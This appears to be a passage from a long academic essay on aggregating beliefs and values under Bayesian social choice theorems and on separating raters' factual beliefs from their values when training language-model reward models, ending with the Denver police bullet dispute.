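Mongin separates the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the principle that a people's decisions are legitimate because the people made them. This partly accommodates the objection that an observer should not examine the reasons behind people's consent. Gilboa and colleagues likewise claim only that society cannot use the duellists' agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel should not take place. A council may therefore be right to build a bridge that everyone voted for, and its adviser can still point out that the voters expect incompatible things.

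Spurious unanimity arises in Savage's framework whenever two people have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways. Mongin shows that there will then be an event that one of them considers more likely than not and the other considers less likely than not. If an option delivers each person's preferred outcome in the case that person thinks likelier, both will prefer it to the option with the outcomes swapped.

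Mongin proved in 1995 that Harsanyi's approach fails in these cases. Under some technical conditions, which include differing probabilities, an observer who obeys Savage's axioms and follows every unanimous strict preference must adopt one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. If the observer must also follow a strict preference that some members share while the rest are indifferent, no such observer can exist.

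The policy in the table helps explain why. If an observer gives the groups any positive weights w₁ and w₂, we can divide group 1's gains and losses by w₁ and group 2's by w₂. Both groups still expect to benefit from this rescaled policy, but the weighted total is again −10 in either event. An observer who uses a weighted sum must therefore reject some policies that everyone wants, whatever probability she gives E. According to Mongin, most writers give up the unrestricted Pareto principle and keep the requirement that the observer be rational.

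### Respecting agreement only where beliefs agree

Gilboa and colleagues restrict the principle to options for which all members assign the same probabilities to the possible outcomes. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, society must be indifferent too. The policy in the table does not qualify, because the groups disagree about E.

They prove that this condition holds exactly when society's utility and society's probability are both linear combinations of the members':

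U₀ = w₁U₁ + … + wₙUₙ and P₀ = v₁P₁ + … + vₙPₙ, where v₁ + … + vₙ = 1.

Surprisingly, a condition about agreed probabilities determines what society believes when people disagree. The proof begins with an event that everyone thinks has a probability of 1/2. All members are indifferent between receiving a prize if the event occurs and receiving the same prize if it does not, so society must also be indifferent and assign the event a probability of 1/2. Gilboa and colleagues extend this to other events by using Savage's framework, which lets one divide events as finely as one likes.

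With equal belief weights, society gives E a probability of 0.5 and rejects the policy, since the total is −10 in either event. The theorem does not require the v's to match the w's, or even to be positive, though further conditions can rule out negative weights. A society could therefore rely heavily on engineers' beliefs about injuries without giving extra weight to their preferences about travel time. The proposal for language models needs the same separation, but it takes its probabilities from evidence. Good evidence could give E a probability of 0.95, which is higher than any ordinary average of 0.9 and 0.1.

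Another remedy, proposed in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013), respects more agreements. It requires that a single belief could justify everyone's preference, even if nobody holds that belief. The policy in the table fails this test. If the possible loss were 5 instead of 20, any probability between 1/3 and 2/3 would give both groups an expected gain, so their agreement would count despite their different beliefs. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler treat beliefs more strictly than tastes because, they argue, tastes cannot be wrong, while incompatible beliefs suggest that somebody is mistaken. Moral realists would reply that many values can be wrong, but the incompatible beliefs are enough to cast doubt on the two groups' agreement.

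### Shifting weight to the better predictor

Another option is to keep the full Pareto principle and give up fixed weights. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) considers an agent, such as a robot or a corporation, that acts for several parties. Its policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would raise one party's expected utility without lowering another's, where each party calculates its expected utility from its own beliefs.

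In their example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

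No robot with fixed weights can carry out this policy. With equal weights, splitting scores 20 + 20 = 40 and giving the whole cake to either person scores 30, so the robot always splits. To carry out the bet, it has to change the weights when it sees the cake. Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal policy must choose, after observations o, the action that maximizes

w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[U₂ | o].

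Here P₁(o) is the probability party 1 originally assigned to what the agent has since observed, given the agent's actions, and E₁[U₁ | o] is the utility party 1 would now expect from the action. If the weights start at 1:1 and the agent sees a red cake, they become 0.9:0.1, or 9:1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 9 × 30 = 270, while splitting it scores 9 × 20 + 20 = 200.

The same happens with the groups in the table. If their weights start at 1:1 and E occurs, the weights move to 9:1. Suppose the agent must later decide whether to do something that would give group 1 one unit and take eight from group 2. At 1:1 it would refuse, but at 9:1 the score is 9 − 8 = 1, so it goes ahead. If group 1 outpredicts group 2 by the same ratio on a second, independent event, the weights become 81:1. Group 2 therefore loses influence even over decisions unrelated to the events it misjudged.

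If the parties have the same beliefs, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are always equal and the ratio of the weights never changes. Critch and Russell derive Harsanyi's formula as this special case. This result gives a formal argument for common facts, because a group that shares them with the others does not lose its say about values by making bad predictions.

The strength of the argument depends on whether one accepts the bet. For any shared probability that the cake is red, the bet has a total value of 30, compared with 40 for splitting. Alice and Bob prefer the bet only because each expects to win, as each duellist does. Someone who agrees with Mongin about spurious unanimity would not try to satisfy this preference, and so would not need to shift the weights, but would need another source of probabilities for comparing policies. Critch and Russell's concern is practical. They hope nations will be more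 willing to share a powerful AI system, instead of racing to build separate ones, if each expects by its own beliefs to do well from sharing.

### Evidence that an average leaves out

Averaging people's beliefs, an obvious way to get common probabilities, can discard what they know. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, someone draws a card from a shuffled pack with one Joker. Alice and Bob must choose between a bet that pays them both if the card is ordinary and one that pays them both if it is the Joker. Before they choose, Alice learns privately that the card is not black, and Bob learns privately that it is not red. Each now gives the Joker a probability of 0.04, so they both prefer to bet on an ordinary card, even though their combined information shows that the card is the Joker.

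Mongin and Pivato call this complementary ignorance. Alice and Bob agree about the probabilities and utilities of the two bets, so Gilboa and colleagues' condition requires society to follow them, and averaging 0.04 and 0.04 still gives 0.04. One could reply that the condition was meant only for beliefs people hold before they receive private information. Mongin and Pivato answer that the line between beliefs held before and after receiving such information is partly a matter of convention, and that people's beliefs when they make real decisions normally reflect information they already have.

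Communication can help, as a similar example of Mongin's shows. Two people each draw a ball from an urn of mostly black balls, and each privately sees a white one. When asked whether they have drawn an even number of white balls between them, both think it unlikely, since the other person's ball was probably black. If they hear each other's answers, each can infer that the other also drew white, and both change their minds.

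There is also more than one way to average probabilities. The arithmetic average is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of people. The geometric average multiplies the probabilities that people give to each possibility, takes the appropriate root and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the two groups in the table, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for E, both see new evidence that is nine times as likely if E is going to occur as if it is not. If they average arithmetically before updating, they get 0.5, which the evidence raises to 0.9. If they update first, they get about 0.99 and 0.5, which average to 0.74. The geometric average gives 0.9 in either order.

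Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, report a 2021 theorem by Dietrich that resembles the one by Gilboa and colleagues but yields a geometric average. This average also solves the card problem. Alice gives black a probability of zero and Bob gives red a probability of zero, so multiplying their probabilities leaves only the Joker. But anyone who wrongly gives a possibility zero probability also eliminates it for the group. And if two people start at 0.5 and each reaches 0.8 from independent evidence, both averages give 0.8, whereas the combined evidence supports about 0.94. One has to examine the evidence to know whether it was independent.

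Pivato and Tchouante argue that what society believes and how it weighs people's interests should not have to be settled by a single theorem, because the first is an epistemic problem and the second an ethical one. Their approach relies on events whose probabilities people can nearly agree on even when their beliefs are very different. For instance, people who disagree about next year's rainfall may all think there is about an even chance that a late decimal digit of the exact figure will be odd. They apply the Pareto principle only to preferences about sequences of options based on such events, where the disagreement about probabilities shrinks towards zero. They show that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, but its beliefs may be anything.

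Of these results, this one best fits the proposal to share facts, because it leaves the probabilities to whatever method is best at finding them. But it doesn't protect against a bad method, since an observer with absurd beliefs about injuries could still satisfy the theorem.

### Putting utilities on one scale

So far, +10 and −20 in the table have meant the same amount for both groups. Savage's framework does not justify this, because a person's choices reveal her utilities only up to an arbitrary zero and unit. Multiplying all of group 2's utilities by ten would not change any of its choices, but it would change the policy's total to −190 if E occurs and +80 if it does not.

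Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, derives a rule that fixes the scale. It sets each person's worst possible outcome at 0 and best at 1, adds the rescaled utilities and takes the arithmetic average of the beliefs. If the policy in the table involves the best and worst outcomes for both groups, each group's range is 30 and the policy still lowers the total in either event. But if group 2's utilities range over 300 units because other decisions affect it far more, its rescaled gains and losses from this policy are a tenth as large. The policy would then raise the total by about 0.27 if E occurs and lower it by about 0.63 if it does not.

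Brandl shows that this is the only rule that satisfies six axioms. One extends Gilboa and colleagues' restriction to changes in a person's preferences, and another, anonymity, requires the rule to treat everyone alike. Equal treatment is attractive for utilities but much less so for beliefs, because it gives a geologist and someone who thinks the earth is flat the same influence over society's estimate. Without anonymity, each person gets separate weights for her beliefs and her utilities, and the two may differ.

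The scale is also open to dispute. If the worst that can happen to one person is losing her livelihood and the worst that can happen to another is losing a free afternoon, both losses count as one full unit. One can defend this as a way to give everyone an equal say, but it is a value judgment, and knowing more about the two people's choices would not remove the need for one.

### A shared range is not a shared probability

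When the evidence is weak, an honest adviser may only be able to give a range of probabilities. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, study people who consider a set of probabilities plausible and judge one option at least as good as another only if it does at least as well at every probability in the set. They show that spurious unanimity can arise even if everyone has the same set.

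In their example, two politicians compare the status quo, worth 0 to both, with a reform. In state A the reform gives Ann +30 and Bob −70, and in state B it does the reverse. Both accept that the probability of A lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. At 0.8 Ann expects 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 from the reform, so she cannot say that the status quo is at least as good. Neither can Bob, who expects 10 at 0.2. They agree only because each relies on a different end of the range. The reform lowers their combined payoff by 40 in either state.

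Suppose society must never judge one option at least as good as another when no member does. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, if people's tastes are sufficiently varied, society can then give positive weight to more than one person's utilities only if those people all assign the same single probability, not just the same range of probabilities, to each state.

The ordinary Pareto principle does not constrain society in Ann and Bob's case, so this result is less damaging than it may sound. The problem arises only if society treats their reluctance to endorse the status quo as an agreement it must respect. Kurata and Nakamura cite an earlier theorem showing that, under the ordinary principle, society can give everyone positive weight as long as people's sets have at least one probability distribution in common. They also find that the problem disappears if the new condition applies only where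 people's tastes agree. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), they show that the same kind of condition leads back to weighted sums of utilities when people share exact probabilities but are unsure of their own tastes.

The example gives an adviser a reason to say more than "between 20 and 80 percent". If the adviser adds that the reform is a good prospect for Ann only above 70 percent and for Bob only below 30 percent, they can see that no figure in the range favours them both.

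### From the theorems to a language model

All these theorems assume a known list of parties with known probabilities and utilities. A deployed model has only what people write and choose, and it is hard to infer beliefs and utilities from that. Annotators from both groups in the table would prefer an answer that recommends the policy, so a reward model fitted to their comparisons would score that answer highly.

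The theorems also concern a single decision made on behalf of everyone. A model needs to assign weights to people when one answer or action has to serve them all, as with the advice to the council or an assistant that a team shares, but not when a user is deciding something for herself.

Critch and Russell also assume that the parties choose the agent's policy in advance, and that they know each other's beliefs but still see no reason to change their own. They call the assumption about beliefs critical, and they acknowledge that real parties usually keep some control over an agent after creating it. The users of a language model never negotiate its policy with one another. The company that trains the model can change it at any time and, unlike the observer in Harsanyi's theorem, has interests of its own.

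The theorems combine people's beliefs as they stand, but a language model can give people evidence before they decide. If both groups in the table came to accept a probability of 0.5 for E, each would expect to lose 5 and both would reject the policy. If they instead came to accept 0.9, group 1 would still expect to gain 7, but group 2 would now expect to lose 17. Sharing the facts would then turn an agreement into a conflict, and the council would have to decide how much each group's interests should count.

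## What choices and ratings reveal about beliefs and values

Beliefs and values are hard to infer from choices because people who differ in both can make the same choice. Suppose that two residents, Nora and Omar, both support the lower speed limit, which would add 300,000 hours a year to travel time. Nora thinks it would prevent 2 serious injuries a year, and she would accept 200,000 hours of extra travel time to prevent each one. Omar thinks it would prevent 4, and he would accept 100,000 hours for each. Both therefore value the benefit at 400,000 hours, which is more than the added travel time. Their differences cancel out, as in spurious unanimity, and they vote the same way.

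Both voters would support the limit if it added less than 400,000 hours and oppose it if it added more, so changing the number of hours does not help to tell them apart. Their votes reveal only the product of estimate and weight, and many pairs of numbers have the same product.

The difference matters when better evidence arrives. If a sound study shows that the limit would prevent 2 injuries, Nora will still value the benefit at 400,000 hours and support the limit, but Omar will now value it at 200,000 hours and oppose the limit. A model that is supposed to give them both the same facts and advise each according to their own values has to predict these responses, and it cannot do so from their votes.

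### Why choices do not fix probabilities

The problem is much more general than this example. Suppose a person's choices depend on which of several states of the world turns out to be real. She gives state s the probability p(s), and an outcome x in that state has a utility of u(s, x) for her. The expected utility of an option is the sum, over all the states, of p(s) × u(s, x). Now pick any other probabilities q(s), as long as neither p(s) nor q(s) is zero in any state, and define a new utility function:

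u′(s, x) = [p(s) / q(s)] × u(s, x).

Since q(s) × u′(s, x) = p(s) × u(s, x) in every state, every option has the same expected utility under q and u′ as under p and u, so a person described by either pair makes the same choices. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) concludes that choices of this kind cannot identify beliefs on their own.

*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed by a neurological illness. She privately thinks he has a 10 percent chance of recovering within a year. Extra money would be worth more to her if he recovered, because they could enjoy it together. Suppose it would be worth three times as much. In small bets on his recovery, she would value a dollar paid if he recovers at 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, and a dollar paid if he does not at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Someone who watched her bet and assumed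 that money was worth the same to her either way would infer that she puts his chance of recovery at 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 25 percent.

Economists usually assume state-independent utility, meaning that how much a person values an outcome does not depend on which state of the world is real. Leonard Savage, whose framework relies on this assumption, admitted in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann that the problem was serious, but said he would live with it until something better came along. According to *Belief identification by proxy* (2023), the assumption is reasonable only for people who have no stake in which state is real. Many people do have a stake in the answers to politically contested questions.

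The proposal to share facts requires separating a person's beliefs from her values, since it keeps her values and replaces her beliefs wherever the evidence is against them. Tsakas similarly notes that an investor who asks a property expert about future prices wants the expert's actual beliefs, and doesn't care whether the expert would buy the house. The separation is unnecessary if the aim is only to predict choices. *Belief identification by proxy* points out that every version of the woman's beliefs and utilities gives the same predictions about which bets or insurance policies she will choose. A developer who only wanted to predict which answers raters will choose could ignore the problem for the same reason.

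### Mistakes in reasoning

The people described so far have all chosen correctly given their beliefs and values, but real people also forget things, plan badly and misjudge probabilities. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) represent a person as a reward function, which scores what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all her biases, and Armstrong and Mindermann count false beliefs as a form of irrationality.

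Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce the behaviour observed. More observations cannot reveal which reward function is right, because the result already assumes that the observer can predict the person perfectly.

Choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour does not settle what they want. Suppose a sensible account of a resident is that she wants fewer injuries and is fairly good at getting what she wants. Reversing both parts gives an account in which she wants more injuries and is equally good at getting the opposite of what she wants. The two accounts predict the same behaviour, and computer programs describing them would be almost the same length. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the account most people would find reasonable is more complex than some absurd ones,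 because it has to specify the strength of every bias.

They conclude that an observer must bring "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and they compare this to Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". People judge each other's motives and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share many of these assumptions. Hardly anyone would conclude that a resident who votes against the limit wants more injuries. It is much harder to tell whether she underestimates the injuries or gives them little weight, because both explanations are ordinary.

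### What a reward model learns from a comparison

Reward models face the same ambiguity in the data that developers use to train language models. The logistic formula that turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference is called the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If A's score is 1 higher, for example, the probability is about 73 percent.

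The formula does not record why a rater chose A. Suppose her preference is the sum of how much more believable she finds A, how much more she approves of its values and how much more she likes its style. One rater finds A more believable (+1.5), approves less of its values (−1) and slightly prefers its style (+0.5). Another finds the two answers equally believable and equally well written but prefers A's values (+1). Both totals are 1, so both raters choose A about 73 percent of the time, and repeating the comparison with the same two answers would never distinguish the raters.

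Suppose most raters share Omar's priorities and his belief that the limit would prevent 4 injuries, so the reward model learns to favour answers that recommend the limit. If the correct figure is 2, an answer that follows the proposal would state that figure and advise people with Omar's priorities against the limit, but the reward model may give it a low score. Similarly, a reward model that leans towards one political side could have acquired that lean from its raters' values, their beliefs or both.

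Developers have seldom tried to separate people's beliefs, preferences and values. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers on training language models with human feedback. It found that the methods often assumed people's preferences and values to be stable, universal and objective, and often blurred the line between practical preferences and values. Many of the projects aimed for answers that were "helpful, honest and harmless", which combines a question about facts with at least one about values. Most also gave raters no way to reject both answers.

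### What raters disagree about

A developer could use disagreement between raters as a proxy measure of values if most of it were about values. In *Diverging Preferences*, first released in 2024, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the causes of disagreement in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where the preferences were only slight. Zhang and colleagues read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. One pair can have several causes, so the percentages for the categories add up to more than 100.

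| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to refuse | 5% | 4% |
| How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |

Unclear tasks and matters of style influenced more than three quarters of the disagreements between raters. For example, when someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, raters split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. A method that treated every such split as a conflict of values would mostly learn people's preferences about the length of answers.

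None of the ten categories is for raters who hold different beliefs about the world. The closest is errors, which mixes beliefs with values. Zhang and colleagues note that raters may miss an error or may differ on how much it matters. A rater who misses a false claim has a mistaken belief, while one who notices it and still prefers the answer is judging how much accuracy matters. The researchers also used judgment to sort the pairs, and they agreed with each other only moderately when they labelled the same ones.

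Standard reward models favored one answer about as strongly when raters were divided as when they agreed. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models to predict a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They then measured how often a model would rank a randomly chosen pair that divided raters as more divisive than one that didn't, where guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, their version scored 0.615, against 0.458 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on majority votes, and it predicted which answer raters preferred just as well. This would help a developer find contested answers, but a wide spread of scores doesn't show whether raters differ about injuries, hours or bullet points.

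### Ratings without a settled preference

Some ratings may not express a preference at all. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that they often form a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. In a classic 1964 study, people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers.

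Ghafouri and colleagues checked how consistently people rate similar material, using two datasets where raters had scored such material more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, which collects people's ratings of conversations with language models, a rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 comparisons. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting, at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same help.

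They then examined 44 cases from PRISM in which identical text received very different scores. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", where there was nothing to have a view about, 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, 4 as mistakes in doing the task and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. These proportions cover only ratings known to be inconsistent, so they do not show that most ratings are meaningless. The classification depends on the researchers' opinion of what a person could reasonably have a preference about.

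The inconsistency affects results. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests. It is hard to say which verdicts were right, because a person who scores nearly everything 100 will look very consistent, and removing less consistent raters could remove a more permissive point of view along with the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce better reward models.

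They also note that repeating a question cannot detect when raters interpret it differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and each may apply her own meaning consistently. Developers should then fix the question instead of personalizing the model. Repeated questions cannot detect mistaken beliefs either. If Omar always mistakenly thinks the limit would prevent 4 injuries, he will support it every time anyone asks, and nobody can tell from his consistency whether his beliefs or his values are responsible.

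### Asking for estimates and weights separately

The obvious remedy is to ask Omar how many injuries he thinks the limit would prevent and how many hours he would give up to prevent one. Raters could similarly judge the factual claims, priorities and style of a model's answers separately. This takes longer, and many people have no ready number for either of Omar's questions. Answering a question is also a kind of behaviour, so the developer still needs one of Armstrong and Mindermann's assumptions, in this case that people usually mean what they say. That assumption is safer for questions about necklaces than for questions about politics, where an opponent of the limit might lower her injury estimate to support her conclusion.

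Asking raters about correctness and overall quality separately may not produce independent judgments, either. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which raters' judgments of the two agreed almost perfectly. The raters may have cared about correctness above everything else, or they may have called an answer correct because they liked it.

Paying people for accurate estimates would discourage careless or strategic answers, but it turns the question into a bet and brings back the problem of the woman with the ill husband. Tsakas proposes a way around it. Suppose the husband has entered a drug trial and has a 50 percent chance of getting a placebo. His wife still thinks he has a 10 percent chance of recovering without the drug, and she thinks he would have a 30 percent chance with it. The researcher asks her to bet on whether he got the placebo, rather than on whether he will recover.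 She bets once supposing that he recovers and once supposing that he does not.

By her own beliefs, the answers are 25 percent if he recovers and 56.25 percent if he does not. Let r be her overall probability of recovery. Since the two answers must average out to the known 50 percent,

0.25 × r + 0.5625 × (1 − r) = 0.5,

which gives r = 0.2. The probability that he both recovers and got the placebo is then 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Dividing this by the 0.5 probability of getting the placebo gives 0.1, her real belief about his chances without the drug.

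The method works because, once his health is settled, she has no reason to care which pill he took. It can also be used without a drug trial. The researcher can tell her that a doctor predicts recovery but has a 50 percent chance of being a charlatan, and ask whether the doctor is a charlatan instead of which pill he took. She must believe the stated 50 percent and must update her probabilities correctly, unless the researcher collects further data to adjust for her errors. On a political question, people may also care about the answer to the substitute question. A road safety campaigner, for example, might want the expert who supported her to be genuine whatever happens on the roads. The questions are also so complicated that few developers would put them to thousands of raters.

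### Finding where a person switches

Another approach is to stipulate the facts for residents, so that their own beliefs about the limit's effects don't influence their answers. A researcher asks them to suppose that the limit would add 300,000 hours and prevent a certain number of serious injuries, then varies that number until they change their minds. Someone in group A switches from opposing the limit to supporting it at 1.5 injuries, which gives a weight of 300,000/1.5 = 200,000 hours per injury. Someone in group B switches at 3, which gives 100,000. To avoid fractional injuries, the researcher can fix the number at 2 and vary the hours instead. The person in group A then stops supporting the limit at 400,000 hours and the person in group B at 200,000, which gives the same weights.

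Once we know a person's weights, we can infer their beliefs from ordinary votes. Omar switches at 3 injuries prevented when the researcher stipulates the facts, and he supports the limit the city is proposing. He must therefore think that the city's limit would prevent more than 3 injuries. If he would keep supporting it up to a loss of 400,000 hours, he must expect it to prevent 400,000/100,000 = 4 injuries.

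All this assumes that people accept the stipulation. Suppose Omar suspects officials of understating injuries and mentally adds half to any number he hears. He will switch when the researcher says 2, because he is thinking of 3. The researcher will then infer a weight of 150,000 hours, which reflects Omar's belief about officials as well as his values.

The description must also include everything that matters to the respondent. Group C gives injuries the same weight as group B does but also values the quieter streets at 150,000 hours. If the researcher does not mention noise, C will assume that the streets would become quieter and will switch at 1.5 injuries, as A does. To tell A and C apart, the researcher also has to stipulate the noise level.

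Wording can also move the switch point, since people choose differently when told of a 90 percent survival rate than when told of a 10 percent death rate. The same weight may not hold for both 2 injuries and 200, and the method can't produce a weight for residents who refuse to trade injuries against hours. But for residents who do answer, a few hypothetical questions give a developer a weight that thousands of ordinary comparisons could not.

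### Separating features that occur together

A developer can also construct options that separate features which usually occur together. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses such options to test whether language models infer a person's values from her choices or only her surface preferences. In one example, a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, and these doctors all happen to practise family medicine. An assistant that infers she values clear explanations would recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that infers only a preference for family medicine would recommend family doctors.

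In the benchmark, a model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user. The user might, for example, always prefer an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that puts justice first and writes informally, so either the value or the style could explain every choice. The model then predicts which assistant the user would choose if their writing styles were swapped. The score is the proportion of predictions that follow the value.

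Nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta scored 0.30 on average, and all were below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Longer lists of choices made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 0.25, apparently because their reasoning focused on the surface features. In separate checks, people could tell which option expressed which value, so the descriptions were clear enough.

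A low score may not be a mistake, because the user's choices fit both explanations equally well. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value-aligned choice is not always reasonable. But when they removed the ambiguity by explicitly telling the models to go by the underlying value, the average score rose only to 0.33. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are no longer current, and newer ones may do better. Among the models tested, larger ones did slightly worse than smaller ones.

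The benchmark varies values and surface preferences but not facts, so it cannot test whether a model confuses what a user values with what she believes. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that others could adapt the design. In the speed limit example, the model might see a user who always prefers answers that predict 4 injuries and put safety first. The test would then offer her one answer that predicts 2 injuries and puts safety first, and another that predicts 4 and puts travel time first.

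Building such a test takes a lot of work, because someone has to write options for every combination of belief and value and check that readers understand them as intended. Some combinations, such as putting safety first while expecting few injuries, will also seem strange, because people who put safety first tend to expect more injuries. Raters may react to that strangeness. A model that handles these artificial pairs well may also still confuse beliefs with values in ordinary data, where the two nearly always appear together.

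## Public decisions that divided factual estimates from value weights

A reward model learns from choices that combine each rater's beliefs with her values. Public bodies have sometimes separated the two by asking one group to estimate a decision's effects and another to say which effects matter. The best-known attempt was about police ammunition in Denver, Colorado, in the 1970s.

### The Denver bullet dispute

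In 1974 the Denver Police Department decided to replace its round-nosed handgun bullets, which it thought did too little to stop a person from firing back. The police chief recommended hollow-point bullets, claiming that they flatten on impact and so stop people more effectively, penetrate less deeply and ricochet less often. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups replied that these were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets that caused worse injuries. The proposed *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974) would have banned them.

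Both sides of the dispute over police bullets cited ballistics experts at public hearings and argued for or against particular bullets. According to Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, this confused what a police bullet should accomplish with what each bullet does. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond and his colleague Leonard Adelman, who published their study of the dispute in *Science* in 1976, thought that policy makers were judging ballistics without being qualified to, while ballistics experts were making policy and doing it poorly.

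Hammond and Adelman first found out what mattered to the policy makers and arrived at three dimensions: stopping effectiveness, the probability of serious injury and the probability of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each dimension. Finally, Hammond and Adelman gave the dimensions equal weights and combined them with the ratings. One can write such a rule as

score = w₁ × S + w₂ × I + w₃ × B,

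where S is a bullet's rating for stopping effectiveness, I its rating for avoiding serious injury, B its rating for avoiding harm to bystanders, and each weight is 1/3.

They recommended a bullet that the experts rated better than the standard one on all three dimensions. This was possible because the danger to bystanders depends largely on how deeply a bullet penetrates, while stopping effectiveness depends largely on the width of the entry wound. The police department and the city council accepted the recommendation, and the police began using the bullet.

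Denver was therefore an easier case than the speed-limit example. The recommended bullet beat the old one on all three dimensions, so anyone who cared only about those should have preferred it, whatever weights they used. The weights mattered only for choosing among the possible replacements. In the speed-limit example, reducing injuries always meant longer travel times, so separating facts from values would clarify the disagreement but not end it.

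### Who chose the dimensions

Choosing which dimensions to rate was itself a value judgment. None of the three covered, for example, whether residents would trust the police less or whether officers with a more effective bullet would shoot more often. The claim that the bullets were outlawed is also hard to include in a weighted sum, because someone who thinks the police should never use a prohibited weapon would not change her mind if it scored well for bystander safety.

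Even the number of dimensions can change the result. Dhami and Mumpower report that the experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were "almost perfectly confounded", meaning they rose and fell together. The invented ratings below, from 0 to 100 with higher being better on every dimension, show why this matters.

| | Stopping effectiveness | Avoiding serious injury | Avoiding harm to bystanders | Average of all three | Average if the two kinds of harm count as one |
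|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bullet | 40 | 45 | 45 | 43.3 | 42.5 |
| Bullet X | 90 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 60 |
| Bullet Y | 60 | 55 | 55 | 56.7 | 57.5 |

Y wins when the three dimensions have equal weights. If the researchers had combined the two kinds of harm into a single dimension called safety and again used equal weights, X would have won. The ratings are the same in both cases. The winner changes because the first rule gives safety two thirds of the total weight and the second gives it half, though both rules sound neutral. X wins whenever stopping effectiveness gets more than about 45 percent of the weight.

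Equal weights are as much a value judgment as any other weights, and their meaning depends on how researchers divide and scale the dimensions. A language model that lists four considerations against a policy and two in favour may create the same problem if readers count them.

*An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition*, published in 1975 by the National Institute of Law Enforcement and Criminal Justice, summarizes work by the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories, which compared cartridges partly by their potential to incapacitate people. The laboratories were also supposed to draft guidelines for choosing ammunition. Their measurements could have supplied part of the ratings in Denver, but such guidelines also require a judgment about how much incapacitation matters compared with injury.

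### Checking the experts

Researchers can often check experts' estimates against what happens. In another of Hammond's studies, 21 highway engineers judged the safety of 40 highways from ten features, such as lane width, and the researchers could compare these judgments with accident rates averaged over seven years. Researchers have no such record for value weights and can only describe them, for example by having a person judge many cases and fitting an equation that predicts her judgments from each case's features.

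Such descriptions can be accurate. Hammond's student Todd asked ten clinicians to estimate the intelligence of 78 patients from Rorschach inkblot tests. Equations fitted to each clinician's judgments of half the patients predicted the judgments of the other half with a median correlation of 0.85. Because the patients had also taken IQ tests, Hammond could see that some clinicians relied on features of the inkblot responses that did not predict intelligence. By contrast, an equation showing that a council member gave bystanders no weight would not show that she had made a mistake.

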